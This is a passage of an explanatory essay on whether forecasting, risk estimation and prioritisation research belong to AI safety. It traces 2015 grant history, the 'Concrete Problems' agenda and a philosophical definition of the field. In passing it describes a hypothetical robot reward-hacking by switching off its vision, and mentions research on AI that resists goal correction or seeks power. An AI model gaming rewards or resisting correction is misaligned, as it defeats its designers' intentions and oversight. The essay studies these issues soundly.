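# Does research on AI timelines, risk and priorities count as AI safety work?

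## The kinds of research at issue

AI safety is, loosely, the effort to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Companies, charities and governments fund research under that name. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) looked at how researchers and organisations use the term and found no consensus on what makes a topic part of the field.

Suppose a foundation has a fixed sum for AI safety research and receives two applications. One team wants to examine a language model's internal computations to work out how it produces its answers. Another wants to estimate when human-level AI will arrive. The foundation would probably accept the first project as AI safety without hesitation. The disagreement is over whether the second belongs in the same budget.

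One could argue that it does, because anyone trying to prevent harm from AI would plan differently with five years left than with fifty. One could also argue that it doesn't, because publishing the study does not itself make any AI system safer. Or the foundation could decide that the study deserves money, but from a different budget. Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, set up a grant programme just for forecasting, which it announced in *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program*.

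*Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a forum post from 2026, estimates that effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. The figure is rough, because it is the author's own tally and a commenter from one of the organisations listed corrected part of it. The author, who once ranked first on the prediction-market site Manifold, thinks the spending has achieved little. Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that forecasts about AI shape people's careers and much of the wider debate. Resolving their disagreement about the value of forecasting would not settle whether a forecast about AI is AI safety research.

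### The basic terms

Technical AI safety research is research on AI systems themselves. It aims to make them behave safely, for example by training a model to give answers that people prefer, or to show whether they do, for example by testing a model for dangerous abilities. Some people would define the whole field this way. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, defines AI safety as "an area of machine learning research" that looks for the causes of unintended behaviour and develops tools to make systems work safely and reliably (quoted in Harding and Kirk-Giannini).

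AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Two people who name different years may still agree about how fast AI is improving, because one may mean a system that can do any desk job and the other a system that can run an AI laboratory without human help. Careful forecasters spread their probabilities over many years, so "2035" often means "as likely as not by 2035".

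A risk estimate is the probability that someone gives to a stated harm from AI. It may include a date, as in "a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction this century." It may also leave the date out, as in "a 10% chance that people lose control of the first AI system more capable than they are," which someone could believe without any idea of when such a system will arrive. Someone could also expect human-level AI within five years and think it will be perfectly safe, so a short timeline doesn't imply a high risk estimate.

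Many of these numbers come from the wider practice of forecasting. In judgmental forecasting, people give probabilities to future events, and someone later scores those probabilities against what happened. A common scoring rule, the Brier score, takes the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who said 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues developed the modern version of judgmental forecasting and showed that some people are unusually good at it. Other ways to arrive at a timeline include extending a measured trend and reasoning from premises about how AI development works.

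Prioritisation research is research on which problems or projects should get the next unit of money or labour. The largest problem in the world can still be a poor place for another million dollars if so many people already work on it that the extra money would achieve little. A timeline or risk estimate becomes part of prioritisation when somebody uses it to compare options, because the estimate alone doesn't settle what to fund.

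The vocabulary outside these few terms is messy. In *Macrostrategy research*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours uses "macrostrategy" for a loose collection of work that includes sketching how an intelligence explosion might unfold and arguing about which problems to prioritise. It says this work has no single agreed name and overlaps heavily with what people used to call "global priorities research". It also treats macrostrategy as a different career from technical AI safety.

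### Two meanings of "prioritisation research"

Cause prioritisation compares whole problems, such as AI risk and pandemics. Within-field prioritisation compares projects that address the same problem, such as two ways of reducing AI risk. People use "prioritisation research" for both, sometimes without noticing.

An exchange from 2020 shows how this happens. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that tries to influence funders and other decision-makers connected with effective altruism, held a question-and-answer session on the movement's forum (Rethink Priorities, 2020). A user named EdoArad asked which efforts "within prioritization research" lay outside the organisation's scope and deserved more attention. Peter Hurford, one of its two directors, answered that he wasn't sure what the term covered, then gave technical AI safety research as something the organisation did not do and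 very likely never would. EdoArad was surprised by the mention of technical safety, having used "prioritisation research" to mean work on understanding how important a problem is, as opposed to work on solving it.

Michael Aird, a researcher at the organisation, asked EdoArad whether the term covered research on how much to favour technical AI safety over AI governance, only research that compares AI risk with biological risk, or only choices as broad as the one between the long-term future and the welfare of animals alive today. EdoArad wanted to include all of it, from ranking individual interventions to basic research that might improve how people set priorities.

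Aird's comparison of technical safety with governance is within-field prioritisation, and his other two examples are cause prioritisation. The difference matters for the budget question because a comparison between two AI projects keeps the money in AI whichever project wins, while a comparison between AI and biological risk might lead to a recommendation to spend it on vaccines. Someone could count the first kind of comparison as part of AI safety but not the second.

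Even EdoArad's line between understanding a problem and solving it turned out to be blurry. Linchuan Zhang, another researcher at Rethink Priorities, pointed to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that helped set the field's early technical agenda. The paper picks out problems for machine-learning researchers to work on, which Zhang thought arguably made it prioritisation research. Zhang also thought that someone who knows AI well was arguably the right person to write it.

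### Five types of research

Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson sorted this work more systematically in a 2019 publication for Convergence, an organisation that studies how to reduce existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects). They begin with three levels, each providing the starting point for the one below it.

Values research is at the top. It is roughly ethics, the study of what people should care about. One AI example is whether a conscious AI system's suffering matters as much as a person's. Once people have settled on values, they can pick a high-level goal, such as minimising existential risk. Strategy research is "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal", such as working out how to divide money between AI and other existential risks, given how large and how near each one is. Tactics research comes below that and covers how to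 carry out a part of the plan. Their example is how to foster trust between the American and Chinese governments, with the aim of reducing competition over human-level AI.

Two more types of research support all three levels. Informing research studies what the world is like, and the authors include risk levels and timelines in it. A strategist may have a model of how money should shift if AI is ten years away instead of forty, but somebody still has to find out which it is. Improvement research makes the other types better, for example by borrowing a method from economics or computer science. A study of how to identify reliable AI forecasters would be a reasonable example.

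A study of when human-level AI will arrive looks like informing research. But Rozendal and colleagues say in a note that research often falls into several classes at once, and that they prefer a broad definition of strategy research that includes finding out facts that matter for strategy. A timeline study can therefore be both informing research and strategy research. Rozendal and colleagues were also arguing that strategy research deserved more money, and more work qualifies under a broad definition.

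The scheme has no obvious place for technical AI safety research. An experiment on a language model might count as informing research if its main use is to show people how dangerous such models are. If the experiment is a step towards a safer model, it looks more like implementation, which in the scheme means the actions that follow from a plan and can include more research. On that reading, interpretability work is one of the options strategists choose between.

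The scheme also doesn't map neatly onto the distinction between cause prioritisation and within-field prioritisation. Rozendal and colleagues treat all existential risk reduction as a single cause, so for them a comparison of AI with engineered pandemics takes place within one cause. A funder with separate "AI" and "biosecurity" budgets would call it a comparison between causes. Neither usage is wrong, since they differ in how broadly they define a cause. Treating AI risk and pandemics as separate causes is more convenient when the dispute is about the boundaries of AI safety.

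Convergence Analysis later split strategy research into four parts. Researchers map the available actions and their possible consequences, combine actions into strategies, model what each strategy would cause, and then prioritise between the strategies. On this account, prioritisation is only one part of strategy research. It also happens outside what would normally be called a research field, when people choose between concrete ways of carrying out a plan, such as recruiting safety researchers by email or in person.

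### Three questions that people run together

When people argue about whether a forecasting project "counts", they may be arguing about whether it is valuable, whether it is research, or whether it is AI safety research. A project can fit some of these descriptions and not others.

Plenty of valuable work isn't research. Rozendal and colleagues accept that if enough good strategic advice already exists and few people act on it, money would do more good spent on lobbying than on further study. A project can also clearly be AI safety research and still waste money, for example if a team spends two years on an interpretability method that nobody can use to predict or change what a model does.

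Forecasting makes it rather hard to say what counts as research. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* describes people correcting a prediction market from 57% to 53% on some AI question and feeling that they have improved the world's knowledge. They have made a forecast, but few would call it research. A study that puts the same question to a panel of specialists, records their reasons and compares their answers with the outcome has a much stronger claim to be research, even if the individual probabilities are identical.

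During the same question session at Rethink Priorities, someone asked the staff which efforts for the long-term future had the highest expected value. Hurford answered that it was figuring out which of those efforts to prioritise. Although he valued this work most, he distinguished it from technical AI safety research, which he was glad other people did.

Budgets help to explain why people merge the questions. If the only large source of funding is for "AI safety", telling a forecaster that her work is something else sounds like telling her that it is worthless. The category also affects what evidence of success a funder will ask for. Rosenberg, in his reply to *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, wants people to judge his institute's work alongside think tanks and organisations that publish data as a public good, where benefits are spread out and hard to trace.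 The post had contrasted forecasting with cage-free hens and malaria nets, whose results can be counted. A funder who accepts Rosenberg's comparison will be more patient with forecasting, whether or not she thinks of it as AI safety.

### Seven test cases

Any proposed definition of AI safety research has to include or exclude particular projects. These seven cover most of the disagreement.

1. An interpretability study of a model. Researchers observe the computations between a model's input and its output and try to explain how the model gets from one to the other. They hope that the explanation will help them to predict the model's behaviour and to steer it.

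2. A test for dangerous biological capability. Testers find out whether a model can give useful help to someone who wants to make a pathogen. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe the chemical equivalent, in which testers check whether a model will produce instructions for synthesising dangerous compounds.

3. A measurement of AI time horizons. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, give the same tasks to an AI system, and estimate the length of task that the system completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. Repeating this for successive systems gives a trend, and the research organisation METR publishes the best-known series, in which horizons have grown quickly.

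4. An expert survey on the arrival of general AI. Researchers ask specialists for the probability that AI will match people across most kinds of work by various dates, and then report the spread of answers. Some surveys question a new sample each time, while a panel study returns to the same people.

5. An argued estimate of the probability of catastrophe. An author breaks the route to disaster into steps, gives each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened, and multiplies. With three steps at 80%, 50% and 20%, the answer is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 8%. Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite as an attempt to quantify the risk, is a well-known work of this kind.

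6. A comparison of two safety agendas for the next grant. A funder can afford either more interpretability work or more work on scalable oversight, which is the search for ways to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. An analyst estimates how much each agenda would reduce AI risk for the same money.

7. A comparison of AI risk with pandemic risk. An analyst asks whether the next million dollars would prevent more harm in AI or in pandemic preparedness, and the answer may be that it should leave AI altogether. 80,000 Hours, which steers many of its readers towards work on AI, lists the question of whether it is right to focus on AI so heavily as one for macrostrategy researchers to examine.

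## How forecasting and technical work came to share a field

Work resembling most of these seven cases developed in the same few organisations, often funded by the same grants. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser ran one of them, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on mathematical questions about how to keep a very capable AI system under control. That year he wrote a post about strategic research on AI risk and compared such research with Norman Rasmussen's analysis of nuclear plant safety.

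In 1975, Rasmussen's team reported to the US nuclear regulator on how likely a serious reactor accident was. There had been too few accidents to estimate this from past cases, so the team started from something that could go wrong, such as a burst pipe, and asked which safety systems would then have to fail before radiation escaped. They estimated each system's chance of failure from the failure rates of its parts, then multiplied those chances by how often the first fault was expected to occur. For example, if a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years and the backup cooling fails one time in 100, that sequence should happen about once in 100,000 reactor-years.

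Most people would call the team's arithmetic nuclear safety research, even though doing it didn't make any reactor safer. That is a decent reason to count estimates of AI risk as AI safety research. The comparison helps less with timelines, because Rasmussen was studying plants that already existed and didn't have to predict when they would be built. He also had records of how often pumps and valves broke, and no such records exist for AI systems more capable than people. Muehlhauser later moved to Open Philanthropy, where he argued for "worldview investigations" into the big questions behind a funder's priorities.

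### The 2015 grants

Major funding came three years after the post. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for a research programme. CSER (2015), a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, announced that most of the money would go to technical research on AI and the rest to work involving fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy.

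Forecasting wasn't among CSER's examples, but the institute's call for proposals allowed it. Applicants could request funding for a single project or a new research centre, and Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) described the centres as focusing on policy and forecasting.

Nearly 300 teams applied for grants from the Future of Life Institute. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million. (A later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives the total as $6.5 million.) Some of the winners were clearly doing technical AI safety research. Paul Christiano proposed to study AI systems that act as their human operator would, without needing approval for each decision. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI wanted to build toy models of an AI system that doesn't resist its programmers' attempts to correct its goals.

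Katja Grace, another MIRI researcher, won a $49,310 grant for AI Impacts, a project on when AI would be able to do almost anything a person can do and what would happen then. She also had $8,700 from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that the two grants together could pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for things like workshops.

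AI Impacts was comparing the computing power of the brain with that of supercomputers to help estimate when people would have enough hardware to run something as complex as a brain. It was also looking for sudden jumps in the history of other technologies to see whether AI might leap ahead with little warning. *AI Researcher Katja Grace* (Kumar, 2016) describes how Grace converted each jump into an equivalent number of years of ordinary progress.

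Nuclear weapons were a jump worth around 6,000 years of progress, the only case well above 100. High-temperature superconductors were close to 100, because the highest working temperature had risen slowly to about 30 kelvin by the 1980s and then reached 130 in seven years. Most technologies showed no jump, or one worth between 10 and 30 years, so Grace concluded that a big jump shouldn't be the default expectation for AI. This work didn't involve examining an AI system or making one safer, but the institute put the heading "AI Safety Research" on its profile of her.

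Other winning projects looked even more like the harder test cases. Seth Baum planned to estimate how likely people were to build artificial superintelligence, when they might build it, and how much various actions would help. His proposal used fault trees, the kind of diagram that Rasmussen's team had used for reactors, so his grant paid for roughly the AI work that Muehlhauser's comparison suggested. Owen Cotton-Barratt received $119,670 for a within-field prioritisation project, which the Future of Life Institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety* describes as a model of how much good extra money would do in different types of AI safety work.

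The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom for a strategic research centre run jointly by Oxford and Cambridge. It was about thirty times the size of Grace's. According to *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016), the centre would develop policies for governments, industry leaders and others to adopt, with an explicit focus on the long-term effects of AI.

This money was for technical work as well as strategy. Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes the grant as paying for "policy and technical research". The Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* quotes a member of the Future of Humanity Institute who expected computer scientists and mathematicians to work at the centre alongside philosophers and policy analysts. The centre hired from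 both groups, and the Future of Humanity Institute's *US IARPA Director Jason Matheny visits* names its recruits as Jan Leike, a machine-learning researcher, and Miles Brundage, who works on AI policy.

The grant list is weak evidence of what counts as AI safety research, because the institute funded such a wide range of work. It also paid for a project on autonomous weapons, $111,757 worth of rationality training for AI researchers, and a study of optimal tax policy in a fully automated economy. The tax study would count as AI safety research if being on the list were enough.

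Open Philanthropy, which added $1,186,000 so that the institute could fund more proposals, said it liked this breadth because the field was too young for anyone to be confident about which directions would matter. It listed general forecasting alongside transparency and robustness among the directions that looked promising, "with low confidence", and gave AI Impacts as its example of forecasting. So forecasting was included because a funder was unsure what would help. That is a good reason to fund it, but it isn't a judgment about the field's boundaries. Some applicants also commented that it wasn't clear which types of research were eligible.

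### A technical agenda for machine-learning researchers

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, had helped it review the first round of applications. In June 2016 he and five colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which gave "AI safety" a technical meaning that many machine-learning researchers could accept. Two of the five, Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had received grants in the 2015 round.

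*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discusses accidents, which it defines as cases where a designer has an objective in mind but the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. It sorts accidents by what went wrong in the design and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

The designer may have given the robot the wrong objective. If it gets a reward only for cleaning, it may knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster (a negative side effect). If it gets a reward for not seeing any mess, it may switch off its own vision (reward hacking). Or the designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often. For example, the robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can't ask the staff about every object on the floor. The paper calls this problem scalable oversight.

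Even with the right objective, things can go wrong while the robot learns. It might experiment with mopping and put a wet mop into an electrical socket, which is a failure of safe exploration. It might also take habits that were harmless in an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous. This is the last of the paper's five problems, robustness to distributional shift, meaning a change between the conditions in which a system learned and those in which people use it. For each problem, the paper suggested experiments that researchers could start right away.

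Someone could work on any of these problems without an opinion about superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues thought that public discussion had dwelt on extreme scenarios, and that this could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". Among the groups doing related work, they put MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute under the heading "Futurist Community", and contrasted that community's more philosophical approach with their own empirical one. They listed predicting the economic and social consequences of machine learning under "Policy", in a set of related problems, and called research on those problems urgent and promising. But a researcher who learned what AI safety was from this paper would have thought it consisted of five engineering problems and that forecasting was other people's work.

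The paper still relied on some predictions about where AI was heading, though it gave no dates or probabilities for them. Its case for immediate work on accidents rested partly on three trends: more use of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), more complex agents and environments, and more autonomy. Linchuan Zhang also points out that choosing these five problems was arguably prioritisation research in itself.

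The agenda was still in use in 2024, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* called it a commonly cited taxonomy for AI safety and checked three of its problems against real-world cases. Technical researchers have also widened it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) discusses it alongside a 2022 list by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which defines safety more broadly to include monitoring AI systems and making their surroundings safer, including protection against cyberattacks that AI makes worse.

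### Technical and strategic work

The Future of Life Institute continued to use the term "AI safety" more broadly. Its *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, an interview with Cotton-Barratt published around the time of its 2018 grants competition, divides AI safety research into technical and strategic work. Technical work makes AI systems more predictable, more transparent and better aligned with people's goals, while strategic work examines how society can best prepare for powerful AI. The article's examples include the agenda of *Concrete Problems* for technical work and Allan Dafoe's research on the international politics of AI for strategic work.

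The two-way division is the institute's wording. Cotton-Barratt himself placed prioritisation on the strategic side. He said strategy work includes "analyzing the safety landscape itself" and asking which kinds of work there will be plenty of and which too little, so that people can steer resources. The article calls this "cause prioritization", but he was comparing projects that all address AI risk, so in this report's terms it is within-field prioritisation.

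His 2015 project shows how closely such work can be tied to both forecasts and technical research. The model starts with a probability distribution over when human-level AI will arrive. It then estimates how useful each type of work would be in each scenario, allowing for extra money achieving less as more people work on the same thing. Work on near-term scenarios has to happen soon, while work on distant ones can wait and may attract more people later. People are also "near-sighted", meaning they are better at working out what will help with a problem close at hand. In the interview, Cotton-Barratt warned that work for long-term scenarios might turn out to be "completely confused" because researchers had been thinking about the wrong type of system.

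In a model like this, a forecast can change which technical project gets funded without contributing anything to either project. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that there is a 25% chance that human-level AI arrives within five years. A grant for transparency research prevents 4 units of harm if it does and 1 unit if it doesn't, while a grant for theoretical work prevents nothing in the first case and 2 units in the second. The transparency grant is then worth 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.75 units and the theory grant is worth 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, so the money should go to transparency. If the chance of early arrival is only 10%, the transparency grant is worth 1.3 units and the theory grant is worth 1.8, so the money should go to theory.

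The interview also describes a mathematical model, built by Cotton-Barratt's colleague Max Dalton, of how money and people turn into progress on a safety problem. The model fitted technical research best because the results were easier to track. Research on strategy or ethics might be vital but very hard to score. If a single budget covers both kinds of work, a funder who ranks applications by measurable progress will tend to favour the technical ones, whether or not they do more good. Another colleague, Seb Farquhar, found that strategy, outreach and policy hadn't kept pace with the overall growth in AI safety research.

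Funders also used the strategic label for later grants to AI Impacts. Open Philanthropy gave it $100,000 over two years, through MIRI, for "strategic questions" about the risks of advanced AI. The next grant to it in the Future of Life Institute's records, listed in *AI Impacts* (2023), was $162,000 for "AI strategy and forecasting". Neither label excludes the work from AI safety, but by then funders had a more specific name for it, and some now give forecasting a separate budget.

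### How the words changed

Meanwhile, the meaning of "AI safety" was changing among the people who used the term most. In the essay *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a founding research director of the UK government's AI Safety Institute recalls that people worried about human extinction adopted the term around 2015 to try to make their concern respectable. The term was broad enough to include stopping self-driving cars from crashing, and the writer cites *Concrete Problems* as an example of this broadening.

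This is one participant's view of other people's motives, so it deserves some caution. Amodei and colleagues instead said they left extreme scenarios out because discussion of them was often imprecise. The two explanations are compatible, since a research agenda can be both more precise and easier to mention to colleagues.

The broadening seems to have worked well enough to cause a new problem, which was that using the term "AI safety" no longer made clear that someone was worried about extinction. People popularised "AI existential safety" for that reason. Yarin Gal, who was a research director alongside the writer, accepted the first label for himself but not the second. Others began to say "AI alignment", by which they meant the problem of stopping a superintelligent system from pursuing goals at odds with those of its creators or of humanity.

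The essay's writer described "AI safety" in a 2021 PhD thesis as until recently the most common term for "technical work on reducing AI x-risk" (existential risk). Usage has since changed again. A researcher recently told the writer that they did alignment and not "that crazy safety stuff", and the essay suggests that the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier. It says that "AI safety" is again shorthand for existential safety, though it also covers other concerns, and that political attacks on the term have led some people to say "AI security".

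Most of this history is about which harms belong to AI safety. The argument over forecasting is mainly about which kinds of research belong to it, and one range can widen while the other narrows. *Concrete Problems* covered more harms, including ones as minor as a broken vase, but concentrated on experiments with machine-learning systems. The thesis limited the term to existential risk and to technical work. The institute's interview included a wide range of both harms and research, from privacy to extinction and from reinforcement learning to diplomacy. So people who agree that AI safety should be "broad" can still disagree about whether it includes timeline studies.

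### One community, several kinds of work

In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues asked which social, intellectual and organisational practices built the AI safety community and keep it going. CITP, the technology-policy centre at Princeton where they were colleagues, advertised a talk on the research while it was in progress.

They treated AI safety as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and examined four core sites of its activity: online community-building (through web forums and careers advice), AI forecasting, AI safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (roughly, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions) have merged into one community, whose members now work across technology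 companies, universities and policy organisations. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed the Future Fund, whose grants expanded the community until his exchange went bankrupt.

There is good evidence that the same community supports forecasting and technical safety research, and that the two developed together. The 2015 grants fit this pattern well. MIRI housed both Fallenstein's work on toy models and Grace's forecasting. At the Future of Humanity Institute, Owain Evans worked on how AI systems could learn human preferences, and Cotton-Barratt worked on what to fund. Muehlhauser went from running MIRI to working for one of the programme's two funders.

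But people can share donors, conferences and friends without doing the same kind of research. A climate charity might employ an economist who models carbon taxes and an engineer who improves batteries, but that wouldn't make carbon-tax modelling a branch of battery research. Ahmed and colleagues list AI forecasting and AI safety research as separate sites, though this shouldn't count for much as evidence that forecasting isn't safety research, since they were describing how a community works rather than defining its subject. Their list also includes careers advice, which hardly anyone would call AI safety research, even if it produces many researchers.

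## The view that any research aimed at reducing harm from AI is safety research

Harding and Kirk-Giannini define the field of AI safety by its purpose. On their definition, which they call the Safety Conception, a project is part of the field if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms" that come from developing or deploying AI. Sharing donors and conferences with safety researchers is therefore not enough to make someone's work part of the field.

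Philosophers use "just in case" to mean "if and only if", so under this definition any project with this aim is AI safety research, whatever its methods and however small the harm. No other project counts, even if the people doing it work for a safety organisation.

This view may sound too obvious to need an argument, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect that many safety researchers would agree with it if asked. But they think those researchers often speak and act as if a narrower view were true. They use the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a manifest concept, which is the rule people believe they follow when they apply a word, and an operative concept, which is the rule they actually follow. For example, someone might define AI safety as preventing harm from AI but treat research on biased hiring software as part of another field.

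Since people use the term "AI safety" inconsistently, Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have, an approach philosophers call conceptual engineering. This requires some idea of what the concept is for, and they propose two purposes.

### What the concept is for

One purpose of the Safety Conception is to explain why the work that everybody already accepts as AI safety belongs to a single field. Some safety researchers argue about whether any intelligent agent would have reasons to seek power, while others build software that flags unusual inputs to a machine-learning system. These two kinds of research have very little in common, but under the Safety Conception they belong to the same field because both aim to prevent harm from AI.

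The other purpose is practical. A good concept should help people reduce harm from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think a definition affects how much harm AI does indirectly, by influencing which projects get priority and which experts policymakers listen to.

They compare their definition with two narrower ones. The Catastrophic Conception limits AI safety, entirely or mainly, to catastrophic harm from future systems. The Engineering Conception makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering, defined by its methods.

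On the explanatory purpose, they argue that the Catastrophic Conception splits single research problems in two. Most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models, and the techniques don't much depend on how large the harm is. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained such material. If only the bomb instructions are bad enough to count as catastrophic, the definition separates two problems with the same cause. The Engineering Conception has a different gap, because it leaves out the argument about power-seeking agents, which doesn't use engineering methods.

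Harding and Kirk-Giannini think any definition narrower than theirs would lose connections like these. A broader one would include projects that don't aim to reduce harm from AI, and they find it hard to see what all the included projects would have in common.

For the practical purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects by how much they are expected to reduce harm from AI. The second counts only reductions in catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third counts any harm but funds only engineering. The second and third communities exclude some projects that would have helped, so they probably prevent less harm than the first. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also worry that AI companies could use a focus on distant catastrophes to talk about safety while resisting regulation.

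Someone who thinks extinction would be far worse than any other harm might worry that a safety community open to all harm-reducing research would spread its effort too thinly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would no longer get priority automatically, but the community would still put it first if it did the most to reduce harm. They suspect that other work would reduce harm more.

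The explanatory argument is stronger than the practical one. The practical argument compares communities that rank projects differently, but a definition of a field only determines which projects belong to it, not how to rank them. A community that accepts the Safety Conception could still spend its money badly, and one that accepts the Catastrophic Conception could still fund work on bias from a different budget.

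The ideal community also needs someone to estimate how much harm each project would prevent, which depends on how likely the harms are and how soon they might happen. Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't discuss who would do this. These estimates would come from research on risk, timelines and priorities within the field, so their argument gives such research a larger role than they spell out.

### Where forecasting fits

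Harding and Kirk-Giannini mainly argue that work on social harms such as bias, surveillance and economic damage belongs in AI safety, and they mention forecasting in passing. Their survey of the field includes research that models possible trajectories for AI and predicts how future systems could develop. Later they list attempts to quantify the risk from power-seeking AI among the projects that the Engineering Conception wrongly leaves out. Their examples are Carlsmith's report and a 2023 paper that Kirk-Giannini wrote with Goldstein.

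They don't argue separately for either kind of work, but their treatment of model testing suggests an argument. They call understanding how AI systems behave a prerequisite for preventing harm. A test for dangerous abilities helps someone decide whether to release a model or what safeguards to add, though it doesn't itself make the model safer. A forecast can help with similar decisions about models that don't exist yet. If the test counts as safety research because of the decisions it informs, the forecast seems to count too.

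This definition clearly includes three of the seven test cases. The test for dangerous biological capability and the argued estimate of catastrophe are kinds of work that Harding and Kirk-Giannini place in the field. The comparison of two safety agendas also counts, because the analyst is trying to prevent more harm from AI with the same money.

On this view, the expert survey and the measurement of time horizons may or may not be safety research, depending on their aim. A government could use either to estimate how long it has to prepare, and a company could use either to estimate when it might replace some of its staff. The interpretability study's status also depends on its aim. Harding and Kirk-Giannini include interpretability in AI safety research because understanding a model's computations makes its behaviour easier to predict and steer. But a linguist who used the same tools to examine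 the same computations purely to learn how the model handles grammar wouldn't be doing AI safety research.

The comparison of AI risk with pandemic risk probably doesn't count as AI safety research on this view. The analyst wants to prevent as much harm as possible from any source, and her advice may lead to more harm from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow a project to belong to several fields, but it counts as AI safety research only if it aims to reduce harm from AI. A funder who accepted their definition could therefore pay for prioritisation within AI safety from an AI safety budget, but would usually need another budget for cause prioritisation.

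### Whose aim counts

Suppose a safety charity and an investment firm publish the same chart of AI timelines, made from the same data by the same method. The charity wants to help governments prepare, while the firm wants to know when to buy shares in chip manufacturers. If the aim of research determines whether it is AI safety research, only the charity's chart would count, even though the charts are identical.

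On this view, research on AI timelines, risk and priorities counts as safety work if its author aims to reduce harm from AI. There is some sense in this, since the same map of a coastline can be part of a flood-defence project or a property developer's sales pitch. But authors have mixed motives, and an analyst at a charity may mostly want a promotion. It helps to separate a person's motives from what a project must achieve to succeed. A chemist at a drug company may work only for the salary, but the project still has to produce a drug that treats a disease. An investment firm's research on AI timelines, by contrast, can succeed completely without preventing any harm.

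This reading fits awkwardly with Harding and Kirk-Giannini's own case against the Catastrophic Conception. They imagine two papers with similar experiments, only one of which presents its contribution in terms of future systems. They object to favouring that paper, because the framing is independent of what the experiments contribute. One could say the same about the two charts. Wanting to reduce harm is a much weaker requirement than believing in future catastrophes, as they might reply, but a researcher could still meet it by adding a paragraph to her introduction.

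The funder's aim is easier to check, because grant-makers usually announce what their money is for, but using it as the test gives odd results. The tax study from the 2015 grants would count as safety research, and Grace's work on timelines would not have counted if an investment firm had paid for it. A project whose two funders had different aims could count and not count at the same time.

Classifying research by its likely use would at least treat the two charts alike. It is also close to Harding and Kirk-Giannini's proposal to rank projects by their expected contribution to reducing harm. But a project's likely use can differ from its aim. A carefully planned safety project with almost no chance of success wouldn't count as safety research, though it seems more natural to call it safety research that probably won't work. Use is also hard to predict, and the charity can't stop investors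 from reading its chart.

It is probably better to look at a project's design and ask what its questions and outputs would be useful for. A charity trying to help governments prepare has reason to forecast when AI could help someone make a pathogen, and to pay close attention to early dates even if they are unlikely, because preparations take time. An investment firm has more reason to forecast revenue. If the charity's chart is identical to the firm's, that is some evidence that the charity hasn't thought enough about who will use it. There would still be borderline cases, but people could argue about them using the published work instead of guessing at the researchers' intentions.

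### When the risk turns out to be small

Suppose a researcher estimates that AI has a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction this century. Her study can still be AI safety research, because projects qualify under the Safety Conception by their aims rather than their findings. Similarly, a trial that shows a drug to be useless is still medical research. Her estimate might even reduce harm from AI, if it leads a funder to move money from preventing extinction to preventing AI-assisted fraud.

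Harding and Kirk-Giannini qualify this slightly in a footnote. They write that safety work assumes that the outcome under study is harmful, and that with enough information people could measure whether it had occurred. Research that challenges these assumptions often falls outside the field. The one-in-a-million estimate challenges neither, since extinction would be terrible however unlikely it is. But a philosopher's argument that handing control to AI systems wouldn't be bad for humanity would probably fall outside the field, and an argument that nobody could ever tell whether control had been lost might too.

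A bigger problem arises if the author's aim decides what counts as safety research. A researcher might set out to show that fears about AI are exaggerated, because she thinks regulation is keeping useful products off the market. She isn't trying to reduce harm from AI, so if she and a worried colleague used the same method and both put the risk at 1%, only the colleague's estimate would count. The field would then get its risk estimates mostly from people who were already worried, and a funder who read only those estimates could get a distorted picture.

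Judging research by its design avoids this, because both researchers have designed a study of how likely AI is to cause a particular harm. This approach would also suit Harding and Kirk-Giannini. They suspect that work on catastrophes doesn't deserve top priority, and someone in the field has to be able to test that suspicion.

### Is the definition too broad?

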